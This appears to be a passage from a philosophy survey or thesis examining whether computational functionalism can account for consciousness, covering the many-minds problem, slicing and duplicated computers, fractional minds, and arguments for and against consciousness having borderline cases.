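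Chalmers requires the parts of a computation to correspond to independent parts of the hardware, which would exclude most of these extra computations. To find the value of one bit under a relabelling like this, we generally need to know the state of the whole machine. Stoica rejects Chalmers's requirement, arguing that if a machine had to have the same structure as the data it processes, no universal computer could exist, since such a computer can simulate machines with more symbols or internal states than it has. This would be a good objection to a rule that each part of the computation must match exactly one memory cell, but Chalmers can let a group of cells play the role of one part. For example, a word processor may use eight bits for each letter, and the letters still correspond to separate parts of memory.

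The probabilistic step uses these extra computations to argue that human minds aren't computations. If they were, Stoica says, each brain would support minds with every possible set of beliefs. Most of them would be hopelessly inconsistent, like someone who believes that they live on the tenth floor of a single-storey house. This remains so even if we count only minds that remember reading his argument. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that the mind is a computation, and $C$ the observation that one's own mind is reasonably consistent. By Bayes' theorem,

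$$P(H\mid C)=\frac{P(C\mid H)\,P(H)}{P(C\mid H)\,P(H)+P(C\mid\neg H)\,P(\neg H)}.$$

He takes $P(C\mid\neg H)$ to be 1 and $P(C\mid H)$ to be almost 0. If the latter is $10^{-100}$, someone who began with even odds on $H$ should now give it a probability of about $10^{-100}$.

Setting $P(C\mid\neg H)$ to 1 is generous, since people have dreams and delusions whatever minds are made of, but setting it to one half would barely change the result. The result depends mainly on $P(C\mid H)$, which is tiny only if the scrambled computations count as minds. On an account of implementation like Chalmers's, a brain might implement one relevant computation or a few, and natural selection would favour brains whose beliefs are mostly consistent. Stoica replies that the inconsistent minds would survive selection anyway, because they share a body with one that copes. That is right if they exist, but a functionalist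 who accepts Chalmers's conditions has no reason to think they do.

Even if all these minds exist, we need a way to assign probabilities to being each one. Stoica says that no mind is favoured because we can reinterpret any of them as any other. But this doesn't show that we are equally likely to be any of them, just as being able to swap the numbers on a loaded die doesn't make it fair. He needs a further principle that we should consider ourselves equally likely to be any of the minds, and that principle may undermine the argument's own evidence. A mind with wildly inconsistent beliefs could also believe that it had checked them and found them consistent. If most minds that remember the argument are like this, remembering that one checked is poor evidence that one's beliefs are consistent.

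Stoica admits that a consistent computation could follow the same reasoning and wrongly conclude that it isn't a computation, which he calls a "false positive". A test that gives false positives can still be good evidence if they are rare, but the only reason to think they are rare here relies on the same way of counting minds. So the argument counts against combining the many-minds reply with a very liberal view of implementation, but has little force against the reply on a strict view.

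### Slicing a computer in half

The question of how many minds there are can also arise when a system implements one computation twice. In *The “Slicing Problem” for Computational Theories of Consciousness*, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2022) imagine a computer that runs on water. A stream in a pipe stands for 1 and no stream stands for 0. In an AND gate, two streams collide and fall into a cup that leads to the output, while a single stream shoots past the cup and drains away. Swapping the output and the drain gives XOR. Feeding an AND gate's output and a constant stream into an XOR gate gives NAND, and NAND gates are enough to build any logic circuit.

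The gates have the same shape throughout their depth, so if someone slides a thin sheet down the middle of every pipe and gate, each half of the water keeps doing what the whole did. There are now two computers performing the same computation, and food colouring added to one half never reaches the other. A button moves the sheet in and out.

If the original computer was conscious, a functionalist must say whether pressing the button changes the number of minds. Under the *token* interpretation, as Gómez-Emilsson and Percy call it, each run of the computation has its own mind, so pressing the button turns one mind into two. Adding more sheets would create more minds, until the channels were too thin for water to flow properly. Under the *type* interpretation, identical computations share a single mind, so there is still only one after the button is pressed.

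The type interpretation only postpones the difficulty, because the halves can begin to differ. If the smallest difference produces a second mind, then a tiny disturbance has the same effect as the button had on the token interpretation. If the difference must first reach a threshold, the same problem arises there. If the second mind appears gradually, then part of a mind must in some sense exist, and it is unclear which half contributes it. The type interpretation may also have odd moral consequences. If Alice, Bob and Carol are suffering in slightly different ways, making their states identical would reduce three sufferers to one, even if it made one of them suffer more.

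Gómez-Emilsson and Percy think many people will object to the idea that inserting a sheet could create a rich experience without changing the amount of matter. They allow that a functionalist can accept this. Functionalists never said that experience is proportional to mass, and the same amount of material can make different numbers of copies, as when the paper in one large hardback is enough for two pocket editions of the same novel. The suddenness of the change is harder to accept, but the sheet does make a large causal difference, because it stops water from crossing between the two sides of every pipe.

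### Fractions of a mind

Bostrom defends Duplication, the view that two brains in identical states have two experiences, against Unification, the view that they share one. He argues that under Unification, copying a brain in agony would not increase the amount of pain, so there would be no objection to it on that ground. Unification is also troubling if the universe is infinite, because every possible human brain state would then almost certainly exist somewhere already, and nothing we did could add to the world's pain.

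Bostrom's other main argument is about evidence. In an infinite universe, some observers will mistakenly measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as 3.1 kelvin when it is really 2.7. We can trust our own measurement because many more observers get the right figure. But if identical experiences count only once, there may be as many experiences of reading 3.1 as of reading 2.7, and our measurement would be no evidence of the true temperature. Bostrom also finds it odd that a brain might stop producing experience at 10:34 one evening because it had entered a series of states another brain had already gone through.

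Bostrom accepts Duplication and then asks when the second experience appears. In his copper-wire computer, as in the water computer, the important change is the loss of the counterfactual connection between the two halves. If an engineer separates the components one at a time, larger stretches of the circuit run in duplicate with each step. Bostrom says that a stretch adds experience once it is large enough to have produced that experience by itself. Part of a stream of experience can therefore exist twice before the whole stream does.

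Computers with unreliable parts are a harder case. Suppose a computer with faulty gates goes through the right states. Bostrom thinks we may say that it implemented the program if no faults occurred on this run, but that it only mimicked the program if faults occurred and the gates gave the right outputs by luck. But the gates might be random by nature, giving the right output 99% of the time with no hidden mechanism that either works or fails. As this randomness increases, there seems to be no point at which a full experience vanishes. He concludes that the *quantity* of experience falls smoothly, so that a system might have 0.85 of a mind. A pain would feel the same as before, but there would be less of it, in the same sense that there is less pain when one person has it than when two people do.

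He uses this to criticise Chalmers's "fading qualia" argument. Chalmers imagines replacing a person's neurons with silicon chips that do the same job, and thinks it implausible that the person's experience would fade without their noticing. But if only the quantity of experience fell, the person would have nothing to notice.

Fractional minds could also give functionalists an answer to the vagueness version of the argument. If every quantity above zero counts as some experience, consciousness would stop only where the outputs no longer depended on the inputs, which is less arbitrary than a cut-off at 93%. But a machine whose gates were barely better than chance would then still have a small fraction of a mind, and Bostrom gives no formula for its size. He also allows that it may be indeterminate whether such a machine implements the program, and suggests that we could treat fractional minds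 as a way of making our original concept of a mind more precise.

### What the reply costs

Anyone who accepts the many-minds reply needs a rule for counting minds. A brain that implements a relevant computation probably also implements others that each leave out a single unimportant neuron. If each implementation has its own mind, an ordinary person has an enormous number of almost identical minds, and a headache has an enormous number of sufferers. A defender of the reply can't avoid this just by saying that computations in the same matter share a mind, because the reply counts several minds in Shagrir's machine, and those minds share all of their matter.

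Bostrom's treatment of the copper wires suggests a better rule: count two minds only where two computations could have diverged substantially. The computations with and without the unimportant neuron can't diverge much, so they would count as one mind. In the machine with four voltage bands, each automaton can be in any state whatever state the other is in, so there would be two minds.

However, independence comes in degrees. In the S-P-S-P chain, a digit that is 1 on the 5-volt reading must also be 1 on the 2.5-volt reading, so neither automaton is fully independent of the other. A leaky sheet in the water computer would also make the computations only partly independent. The number of minds could then be vague even if the system was determinately conscious. A functionalist who wants a determinate number too must accept either an exact boundary or fractional minds.

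None of this contradicts the sufficiency claim. To refute it, a critic would need to show that the machines described here could not contain more than one mind. Our confidence that each person has one mind is not enough, because it is based on brains, and nobody has shown that brains work like Shagrir's machine. If someone found a second complex automaton of this kind running in ordinary human brains, the many-minds reply would be much harder to accept, because each of us would have to ask which of the two minds we were.

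## Why consciousness is thought to be determinate

Someone who concludes that one machine has two minds can still hold that each mind determinately exists. Most philosophers who have taken a position treat consciousness as determinate. *Borderline consciousness* (Schwitzgebel 2023) lists eleven works that do so, including works by Colin McGinn, Searle and Chalmers, and only four exceptions. Schwitzgebel himself argues against the majority view.

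### What the premise says

Write $c(x,t)$ for "there is something it is like to be $x$ at time $t$". The determinacy premise says that for every possible system $x$ and every time $t$,

$$\Delta c(x,t) \;\vee\; \Delta\neg c(x,t).$$

Simon accepts that it can be indeterminate whether someone was conscious for most of some interval, but denies that it can be indeterminate whether they are conscious at a single moment. The premise covers every possible system, including worn circuits and half-built brains, so evidence about healthy adults alone can't establish it.

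The determinacy of consciousness is compatible with experience varying in intensity. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Searle compares consciousness to an on/off switch combined with a dimmer. A system is either conscious or not, but a conscious system can be more or less so. Chin (2015), in *Borderline consciousness, phenomenal consciousness, and artificial consciousness*, points out that a property can come in degrees without having borderline cases, and vice versa. Mass comes in degrees, but any mass above zero is definitely some mass. Pregnancy arguably has borderline cases in its first days, although nobody is more pregnant than anyone else in the relevant sense.

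The premise also allows the content of an experience to be vague. Someone who glimpses a flock of birds is definitely having an experience, even if they see many birds without seeing any particular number of them. So is a patient coming round from an anaesthetic who has no clear idea of where they are or what time it is.

The determinacy premise also doesn't imply that we can tell who is conscious. David Papineau, reviewing Tye's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, mentions earthworms, which move about purposefully but have rudimentary nervous systems. Anyone who accepts the premise can say that there is a fact about whether earthworms are conscious, even though we don't know it. Chin calls octopuses "borderline conscious", but only in the sense that we can't confidently classify them, which is compatible with the premise. We judge other animals by how closely their behaviour and brains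 resemble ours, and octopuses resemble us closely in some respects but not in others. Chin adds that we expect science to settle at least some of these cases, whereas nobody expects science to discover how few hairs make a man bald.

### The light switch

People often express the premise by comparing consciousness to a light. Papineau once described the intuition as "Surely a light is on, or it is not", though he thinks it misleads us. McGinn thinks that life could have emerged gradually, with things like bacteria in between, but that consciousness must have arrived like "a sudden switching on of a light", however limited it was at first.

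Some of the appeal of this comparison comes from logic. "Either the light is on or it isn't" is an instance of the law of excluded middle, $p \vee \neg p$. But so is "either this man is bald or he isn't", even when the man has thinning hair. Supervaluationists count that sentence as true because it holds wherever we draw the line for "bald", although he counts as bald on some ways of drawing it and not on others. So, with $\Delta$ for "definitely", $\Delta(p \vee \neg p)$ doesn't imply $\Delta p \vee \Delta\neg p$. McGinn's own formulation, which Chin quotes, is that a creature either "definitely is conscious or it is definitely not". Because "definitely" appears in both halves, this is the determinacy premise itself rather than a law of logic.

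Chalmers makes the different point that we can't define a mouse's experience into or out of existence. That is true, but we can't define hair into existence either. Agreeing on an exact boundary for "bald" would change the word's meaning without changing how much hair anyone has. Likewise, agreeing on an exact boundary for "conscious" wouldn't change the mouse's experience, so Chalmers's point gives us no reason to think that the word already has an exact boundary.

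The comparison with lights also has limits. When someone switches off an old filament bulb, its glow fades over a fraction of a second, with no obvious instant when it stops being on. Simon's answer is to count a light as on if it gives out any light at all, and he thinks "conscious" works the same way, so that any experience at all is enough. He concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because some people will find indeterminacy at the quantum level. A larger difference is that we know what a very small amount of light consists of, but we have no such account of a very small amount of experience. If it can be vague whether a system has any experience, then a rule that any amount is enough won't remove the vagueness.

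McGinn also argues that consciousness is determinate because we can't imagine the position of a creature for which it is indeterminate whether it has an inner life. Chin replies that McGinn doesn't trust this kind of argument elsewhere. McGinn thinks we can't conceive of how a brain produces consciousness, but he attributes this to the limits of our minds and doesn't conclude that consciousness is non-physical. He would need to explain why those limits don't also account for our failure to imagine borderline cases.

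### Antony on conceiving borderline cases

Michael Antony has the most developed argument from what we can conceive. Someone who has mastered the concept "bald" can think of a man with thinning hair and see that neither "bald" nor "not bald" clearly fits him. Antony holds that anyone competent with a vague concept can conceive of borderline cases like this, so if we understand a concept and still can't conceive of one, the concept is sharp. He sets out four conditions for this ability in *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague?* and uses them to argue that the concept of a conscious state is sharp. He then extends the conclusion to the concept of a conscious creature.

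As Simon reads him, the important condition is that clear cases, borderline cases and clear non-cases must differ along a shared dimension, and that these differences must explain which group each case belongs to. For example, men with full, thin and no hair differ in how much hair they have, which explains why a man with thin hair is hard to classify as bald or not bald.

For consciousness, an experiential dimension such as vividness applies only to things that have experiences. If we imagine an experience becoming fainter, we imagine a faint experience and then nothing. A physical dimension, such as the number of neurons firing together, also applies to systems with no experience. But according to Antony, our concept of a conscious state contains no "material elements", so thinking about fewer neurons firing together doesn't help us see that anything is a borderline case of experience.

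Simon agrees with the conclusion but thinks this argument fails. He says Antony's conditions, as stated, are too easy to meet, because conscious and unconscious things at least have existence in common. Requiring the shared dimension to explain the classification as well may be too strict. Berit Brogaard has argued that this would make even "bald" sharp. The claim about material elements is also a speculative hypothesis about how our minds store concepts. Someone might think the concept of a conscious being includes functional complexity, which would then supply the shared dimension.

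Even if we can't conceive of a borderline case of consciousness, the explanation may not be that consciousness is sharp. Papineau, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, borrows Nagel's distinction between imagining an experience from the inside, by putting ourselves in a similar state, and imagining it from the outside. If we tried to imagine a borderline experience from the inside, the state we put ourselves in would be only borderline conscious, so at best it would be borderline whether we had succeeded. We can easily imagine, from the outside, a borderline case of whatever physical or functional state a theory identifies with consciousness, but it won't look like a borderline case of consciousness to anyone who doubts the theory.

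Concepts can also mislead us. Papineau suggests that many people in the nineteenth century would have denied that anything could be borderline alive, because they thought life required a vital force that a thing either had or lacked. We now count viruses as borderline cases. Antony regards this as a change of concept, but Simon objects that Antony doesn't properly distinguish such a change from the discovery that the old word had been vague all along. Tye objects to the comparison with life on the grounds that if our concept of consciousness changed in the same way, we would have to say that experience had never existed, which is absurd. But people stopped believing in a vital force without concluding that nothing had ever been alive. Papineau suggests that we might similarly give up a mistaken belief about experience while continuing to believe in experience.

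### Simon's argument from zombies

Simon tries to reach Antony's conclusion without relying on a theory of how we store concepts. His argument uses philosophical zombies, which are physically just like us but have no experience. He claims only that we can't rule zombies out *a priori*, by reasoning from the physical facts, not that they are possible.

1. Every borderline case of every predicate has a *positive characterization*, a description that shows a sufficiently competent speaker what makes the case borderline.
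2. Zombies are conceivable. From the physical facts, even together with all the rules for using our words, nobody could deduce that not everything is determinately a zombie.
3. So no purely physical or functional description is a positive characterization of a borderline case of "conscious".
4. No other kind of description is one either.
5. So "conscious" has no borderline cases.

Simon's examples of positive characterizations include being 5'10", which makes someone a borderline case of "tall" in a roomful of ordinary European men, and earning about $200,000 a year, which makes someone a borderline case of "rich" in some contexts. Describing a man as "a borderline case of tall" doesn't count, because it doesn't show why he is borderline. For being 5'10" to count, a rule of usage must make it appropriate to take the attitude that suits borderline cases, perhaps hesitation, towards anyone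 we believe to be 5'10", and the rule must help to explain why such a person is borderline.

Step 3 follows from premise 2 and the definition of a positive characterization, and doesn't need premise 1. Suppose that having a certain number of neurons firing together were a positive characterization of a borderline case of "conscious". Then someone who knew the rules of usage, and supposed that the relevant attitude suits only borderline cases, could deduce that a creature with that many neurons firing together is a borderline case, and so isn't determinately a zombie. But by premise 2, nobody could deduce this from physical facts and rules of usage. For the same reason, descriptions of damaged brains, slugs and signals that barely reach the rest of the brain aren't positive characterizations either.

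Simon defends step 4 by going through the alternatives, and he admits that no general principle excludes all of them. Some descriptions only move the problem. For example, it might be borderline whether a creature is in pain, although it definitely either feels pain or feels nothing. But then we need a positive description of that kind of borderline pain. Other descriptions depend on our ignorance. Tye described someone listening through headphones to quieter and quieter sounds until the listener can't tell whether there was a sound. Simon replies that the experience might stop at an exact point unknown to the listener. Falling asleep is similar.

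He allows one exception. According to *Russellian monism*, physics describes only what matter does, and consciousness depends on what matter is like in itself. If that is right, concepts we don't yet have might give us positive characterizations, and "conscious" might turn out to be vague.

A physicalist can resist the argument by comparing "conscious" to "water". Simon accepts that a mixture of 75% water and 25% of some lookalike may be a borderline case of "water", even if many competent speakers don't realise it. The rules for using the word may tie it to whatever substance fills the lakes, and chemists have to find out what that is. If "conscious" likewise stands for a physical property we have to discover, some physical states could be borderline cases. Simon says "conscious" is exceptional because hardly any rules of usage connect it with physical descriptions. But a physicalist may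 think the word's connection to the brain depends on causes outside anyone's understanding of the word, so understanding it needn't give us any way to recognise the borderline cases.

### Whether vagueness has to be recognisable

In *Is Consciousness Vague?* (2022), Geoffrey Hall argues that Antony and Simon both tacitly assume verificationism, the view that there can be no facts that nobody could discover. Applied to vagueness, this would mean that a case is borderline only if a suitably placed speaker could recognise it as borderline. Few people would accept that an earthworm is conscious only if someone could find out that it is. We would need a reason to think that borderline status, unlike an earthworm's consciousness, must be discoverable.

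Hall also argues that the principle conflicts with *higher-order vagueness*, which is vagueness about which cases are borderline. For example, there seems to be no exact height at which men stop being borderline tall and start being definitely tall. The rules for $\Delta$ and $\nabla$ make the conflict clear. If every vague case could be known to be vague, and nobody can know anything that isn't determinately so, then for any $p$,

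$$\nabla p \to \Delta\nabla p.$$

Now take a man for whom it is vague whether he is borderline tall, so that $\nabla\nabla p$.

- Applying the principle to $\nabla p$ gives $\Delta\nabla\nabla p$. It follows that he is determinately not a determinate borderline case, $\Delta\neg\Delta\nabla p$.
- Applied to $p$, the principle implies that anyone who isn't determinately borderline isn't borderline at all. If the principle is itself determinate, we get $\Delta\neg\nabla p$.
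- But $\nabla\nabla p$ requires $\neg\Delta\neg\nabla p$, which is a contradiction.

If all vagueness were recognisable, the borderline cases of "tall" would begin and end at exact heights, which is hardly easier to believe than that "tall" itself begins at an exact height.

Simon can say that his thesis is weaker than this. He doesn't claim that every competent speaker can know which cases are borderline, and he measures competence mainly by whether people follow the rules of usage, even if they can't state them. That may avoid the contradiction, but it makes premise 1 harder to justify. The thesis was attractive because people who understand a word seemed able to detect its vagueness. If they sometimes can't, it is less clear why every borderline case should have a description that shows what makes it borderline.

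Another way out would be to apply premise 1 only to determinate borderline cases. The argument would then show that no system is determinately a borderline case of consciousness, but would leave open whether some systems are borderline cases without determinately being so. The determinacy premise rules out those cases too.

Hall thinks that even a repaired argument would prove too much, because similar reasoning would apply to words such as "permissible". Many philosophers believe that moral conclusions don't follow *a priori* from non-moral facts. If so, by reasoning like Simon's, no non-moral description could be a positive characterization of a borderline case of "permissible". There might then have to be an exact number of seconds by which it is permissible to be late for a promised meeting. Simon sets evaluative words aside as a special case, but a defender of his argument needs to explain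 why a gap between two kinds of description makes "conscious" sharp but not "permissible".

### Goff and conscious salt

Hall's objections matter less if we understand consciousness so well that we couldn't miss any borderline cases. Goff (2014), in *Orthodox property dualism+the linguistic theory of vagueness=panpsychism*, argues that some philosophers are committed to this. He calls a concept *transparent* if having it is enough to know what it is for something to have the property it picks out. The geometrical concept of a sphere is transparent, because anyone who has it knows that every point on a sphere's surface is the same distance from the centre. If sphericity is David's favourite property, the concept "David's favourite property" picks out the same property, but Goff calls it *opaque* because someone can have it without knowing anything about what it is to be spherical.

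On the linguistic theory of vagueness, "tall" is vague because nobody has chosen between its possible sharpenings, such as "at least 6 feet" and "at least 6 feet 1 inch". Goff argues that if a vague concept is transparent, we must be able to work out its sharpenings just by thinking. He can't find any for "having an inner life". An inner life can be richer or poorer, but that doesn't give us different places to draw the line between having one and having none. Someone who thought "conscious" meant having a certain functional role could make the role more precise, but the property dualists Goff is addressing reject that definition, so they must conclude that consciousness is never vague.

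A physicalist whose concept of consciousness is opaque doesn't have to accept the conclusion. According to Goff, Papineau thinks it is indeterminate whether our concept picks out the capacity for a certain kind of higher-order judgement or the physical basis of that capacity in humans. A silicon duplicate of a person would be conscious on the first reading but not on the second, and nobody could discover these readings by reflecting on the concept. A computational functionalist can say something similar about "implements the right computation". Such a functionalist has reason to reject transparency anyway, because if thinking about experience revealed what it is, we should be able to see that it is a computation, and most functionalists admit that we can't.

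Goff prefers panpsychism, the view that consciousness is everywhere in nature, to laws with extremely precise cutoffs. To support this, he imagines that God turned Lot's wife into a pillar of salt by adjusting one fundamental particle at a time. If she was conscious at the start, the salt is not conscious at the end, and consciousness is never vague, then a slight change to a single particle ended her consciousness. Goff compares a basic law setting that cutoff to a law that blue balloons turn pink when they are made of three kinds of elastic in exact proportions and blown up to an exact diameter. We would look for almost any other explanation before accepting such a law. Goff's explanation is that the salt is conscious too. He doesn't extend the argument to single particles, since a law requiring, say, at least four particles for consciousness wouldn't seem so arbitrary.

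Property dualists who agree with Goff that every large object is conscious no longer need an argument from implementation. If their view is right, being conscious isn't a matter of implementing any special computation, so the constitution claim is false even if implementation is determinate.

### Tye's two kinds of consciousness

Tye had long been a physicalist who defended a representational theory of experience, but he also came to accept panpsychism. In the book that Papineau reviews in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he distinguishes ordinary consciousness from *consciousness\**, a basic what-it's-likeness without any content. Consciousness\* belongs to the simplest physical things, such as electrons, and has no borderline cases. Larger systems acquire it only if they have representations that are "poised" to guide action and deliberation. Trees and rocks have no such representations,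 so unlike Goff's pillar of salt they aren't conscious, although their particles are conscious\*. Tye compares this to a play whose acts may each be elegant, while the elegance of the whole depends on how they fit together.

For Tye, what a human experience is like also depends on what it represents. Seeing red is a state that is conscious\* and represents redness. He can therefore use consciousness\*, which is sharp and uniform, to explain why there is any experience at all, and representation to explain how experiences differ.

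Tye admits that it can be vague whether a representation is poised, for example when it is gradually disconnected from the systems that control action. If it is also vague when the representation stops being conscious\*, then it can be vague whether a large system has any experience, and the determinacy premise fails for the very systems that concern functionalists. Schwitzgebel lists Tye among the exceptions to the view that consciousness is determinate. Papineau instead takes Tye to hold that the transfer of consciousness\* to a larger system is itself sharp. But then some exact arrangement has to determine when the transfer happens, and Papineau can't see why this is less arbitrary than the sharp cutoffs for which Tye criticises other physicalists. Even if a fundamental property is sharp, that doesn't by itself make it determinate which larger systems have it.

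### One's own case

Many people would say they don't need any of these theories, because they know directly that they are conscious. There is hardly anything we can be more certain of, and this certainty doesn't seem compatible with being only "sort of" conscious. It is very plausible that $\Delta c$ holds for someone who is awake and reading.

The determinacy premise, however, is about every possible system. The word "rich" has borderline cases, even though a billionaire is determinately rich and someone with no money or possessions is determinately not. Similarly, a person can be certain of being conscious now while it is indeterminate whether a frog is conscious, or whether they were conscious themselves at some moment during the previous night.

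Looking inward more often wouldn't help much, because we can only examine our experience when we are awake enough to do so, and by then we are clearly conscious. We would find no borderline cases in ourselves whether or not there are any, just as someone who opens a fridge to check the light always finds it on. The headphone experiment avoids this problem, since the listener stays awake while one sound fades. But it concerns whether a particular *state* is conscious, and the listener is determinately conscious throughout because of everything else going on in their mind.

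This matters for the vagueness version of the argument, which needs a system that is a borderline implementer of any consciousness-relevant computation. If that system is a worn circuit, nobody has first-person knowledge of what it is like to be one. If someone showed that healthy, waking brains were borderline implementers, our certainty about our own case would produce the contradiction without the universal premise. But a functionalist would reasonably conclude that we had identified the wrong computation, because such brains should clearly implement the right one.

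First-person certainty is more useful to the multiplicity version of the argument. A person looking at a ripe tomato can be certain of seeing red and not green. If the person's brain implemented computations for both seeing red and seeing green, the functionalist would have to accept that it contains a second mind or explain why only the computation for red produces an experience. This problem would arise even if frogs and worn circuits were borderline cases of consciousness.

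## Accepting that consciousness can be indeterminate

A functionalist can accept that some worn circuits are borderline implementers of the right computation and conclude that they are also borderline cases of consciousness. This avoids the contradiction by giving up the determinacy premise while keeping the link between consciousness and computation. But to persuade the majority who think that consciousness has no borderline cases, a functionalist needs a reason to believe in borderline consciousness besides saving the theory.

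### Four options

Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, argues by elimination that consciousness can be indeterminate. Either nothing is conscious, everything is, a sharp boundary separates conscious systems from the rest, or some systems are borderline cases. He thinks anyone who accepts a broadly naturalistic theory of consciousness should also accept that there are borderline cases.

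He thinks that something contrary to common sense must be true about consciousness, so he doesn't dismiss the two extreme views for being strange. He objects that most versions of them only postpone the choice between a sharp boundary and a vague one. Suppose electrons are conscious. If every pair of electrons and every scattered collection of particles is also a conscious system, then each particle in a person's body belongs to something like $10^{10^{79}}$ conscious systems. A panpsychist who wants fewer has to say which combinations count, and the boundary around them will be either sharp or vague.

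Eliminativists, who deny that anything is conscious, usually mean that philosophers' concept of consciousness is faulty, perhaps because it implies something immaterial. Schwitzgebel offers them a more modest concept, *quasi-consciousness*, which refers to whichever scientifically useful property the standard examples of conscious states have and the standard examples of unconscious states lack. That property, too, will have either a sharp or a vague boundary.

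He therefore argues mostly against the sharp boundary. Naturalistic theories base consciousness on things that come in degrees. According to Daniel Dennett, a state is conscious if it is famous enough in the brain, meaning that enough other processes, such as memory, speech and planning, can use its output. Global workspace theory similarly ties consciousness to how widely the brain shares information. Other theories require flexible learning, or a memory trace that lasts long enough. None of them gives us a reason to expect consciousness to begin at an exact amount of fame or duration of memory. Computational functionalists have the same difficulty with Chalmers's requirement that physical states "reliably" cause the right successors, because reliability also comes in degrees.

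A gradual cause can have a sudden effect, as when steadily cooling water freezes or a beam snaps under increasing weight. But even freezing and snapping take time and pass through intermediate stages, so they don't support a perfectly sharp boundary. Schwitzgebel adds that when water freezes, many of its properties change together, so that we can cut a block out of it or rest a coin on it. Falling asleep, starting to dream and going under anaesthesia don't always involve such a broad, simultaneous change, and we don't find one between species or during fetal development either. If consciousness switched on while memory, attention and planning hardly changed, it would have almost no effects, and our usual evidence for its presence would be weak.

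Perhaps consciousness starts abruptly but very small. Schwitzgebel calls this the *Luminous Penny View*, because owning one cent is definitely different from owning nothing, although it buys hardly anything more. For example, a visual field might shrink to a grey dot, which then disappears. This would explain why so little else changes at the boundary. But it is hard to find an animal with so little experience. A lizard has complex eyesight, so if it has any visual experience, we would expect it to have more than a grey dot. The same reasoning applies to ants and snails. We must then either attribute consciousness to something as simple as a thermostat, which is close to panpsychism, or accept that some animal has rich senses but only a single dot of experience.

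A luminous penny is even less likely in the worn circuit. Suppose the circuit is running a program for the experience of a crowded street. As its gates become less reliable, the program it is supposed to run doesn't get any simpler. So if consciousness ends at an exact error rate, the experience that ends there seems to be of the whole street.

Schwitzgebel's argument won't persuade someone who is more confident that consciousness has a sharp boundary than that any naturalistic theory is true. He admits that such a person can reason in the opposite direction and reject the theories. Epistemicists can also hold that the boundary is sharp but that nobody can locate it. He suggests that the question for them is whether "conscious" is more like "green" or a term from quantum physics for an electron's lowest energy state.

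### The demand to know what it is like

When we try to imagine a snail with a borderline experience, we imagine either a faint experience or no experience. Schwitzgebel agrees, but thinks the task is impossible. We want to know what it is like to be in a borderline conscious state before we accept that such states exist. But there isn't determinately anything it is like to be in one, so any state we managed to imagine would be the wrong one. Someone who looked at a crowd through a filter that showed only determinately bald people would see nobody who was borderline bald, but would be wrong to conclude that the crowd had no borderline bald people in it.

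He compares the objection to a schoolchild's complaint that imaginary numbers make no sense because nobody can count $3i$ sheep. Counting sheep is the wrong test, since the mathematics is consistent and physicists use it. The complaint would be reasonable if we had reason to think that every number must lie on the ordinary number line. Similarly, our failure to imagine borderline experiences would matter if something about consciousness guaranteed that we could imagine every case of it.

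Antony considered the suggestion that the only reason we can't imagine borderline cases is that introspection can't find them. He replied that this doesn't show that the boundary is vague. Schwitzgebel agrees, because his own case for vagueness rests on the graded bases of consciousness. But he thinks Antony then repeats the impossible demand by treating imagining the boundary as imagining what the states near it are like.

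Schwitzgebel replies that even if Antony is right that full competence with a vague concept requires a grasp of its borderline cases, we may not be fully competent with "conscious". In 1500, people used the concepts of gold and life successfully without knowing much about the nature of gold or living things. They might have expected a range of intermediate cases between lead and gold and a sharp line between living and non-living things, but the truth turned out to be closer to the reverse.

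Consciousness also contrasts with baldness in that two people who are awake both seem simply conscious, whereas of two bald men, the one with slightly more hair is closer to being a borderline case. Schwitzgebel answers that not every vague word works like "bald". Cars, buses and bicycles are all equally clear cases of vehicles, although a piece of cardboard used as a sled is a borderline case. He also suggests, more tentatively, that an experience might be closer to the border if it is less vivid or less available to the rest of the mind.

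A good theory of consciousness would make borderline cases easier to think about. Suppose we knew that information in a workspace of size $X$ is always conscious and that information in one of size $X-1000$ never is. Scientists could then study sizes in between, such as $X-360$ and $X-742$, and we might no longer feel that we have to imagine these cases from the inside. Without such a theory, Schwitzgebel can only suggest where to look for borderline cases, such as animals of intermediate complexity, fetuses, and people who are waking up.

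He also mentions experiments in which an image appears briefly before another replaces it. Most people consciously see an image shown for 200 milliseconds, and most don't consciously see one shown for 30 milliseconds. At intermediate durations they are often unsure whether there was an image. If consciousness depends on what a person can report, some of these perceptions may be borderline conscious, because the person can report the image in response to some prompts and not others. As with the sound that fades in a listener's headphones, these would be borderline *states* of someone who is clearly conscious.

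### Papineau on what our concepts pick out

Schwitzgebel holds that "conscious" refers to a single property with borderline cases. Papineau argues in *Could There Be A Science of Consciousness?* that it is indeterminate which property the word refers to.

Suppose scientists find a physical property $P$ that people have whenever they say they are in pain and lack whenever they deny it. Anyone with $P$ also has some more abstract causal structure $S$, which other materials could share. In humans, $S$ fits the reports exactly as well as $P$. A silicon duplicate of a person would have $S$ without $P$. We couldn't find out whether it feels pain by pricking it with a pin and asking, because it has our causal structure and would say "yes" either way. There are many other candidates for what pain is, since we can describe people in physiological, neuronal and computational terms. Some theories also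 make a person's experience depend on their history and surroundings.

Papineau thinks there is no fact, not even an undiscoverable one, about whether the duplicate is in pain. He argues that our concepts of experiences refer to whatever they track in human beings, and in human beings all of these properties occur together. He borrows an example from the philosopher Ned Block about an Inuit word for whale oil. When a petroleum product arrived that looked and worked just like whale oil, people's earlier use of the word need not have settled whether it applied to the new product. Similarly, he thinks nothing settles whether "pain", or even "conscious", applies to the duplicate.

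The comparison seems wrong because we want to know how the duplicate feels, not how to use a word. Papineau attributes this impression to a lingering dualism. We picture pain as something over and above $P$ and $S$, and then wonder whether the duplicate has this extra thing. He adds that the duplicate definitely feels as it does, but it is vague whether its way of being is similar enough to ours to count as conscious.

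This answer is hard to accept as it stands. If the duplicate definitely feels some way, then there is something it is like to be the duplicate, and it is conscious. Papineau can avoid this conclusion by talking about a "mode of being" that even plants and stones have. But then saying that the duplicate has a definite mode of being won't reassure anyone worried about its experience.

Antony's argument in *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness* allows a materialist to respond to the same facts by saying that our concept of a conscious state is sharp but mistaken. Papineau says the concept has always been vague, based on his theory of how such concepts refer. Someone who rejects that theory can grant that $P$ and $S$ always occur together in humans and still think that "conscious" refers to only one of them.

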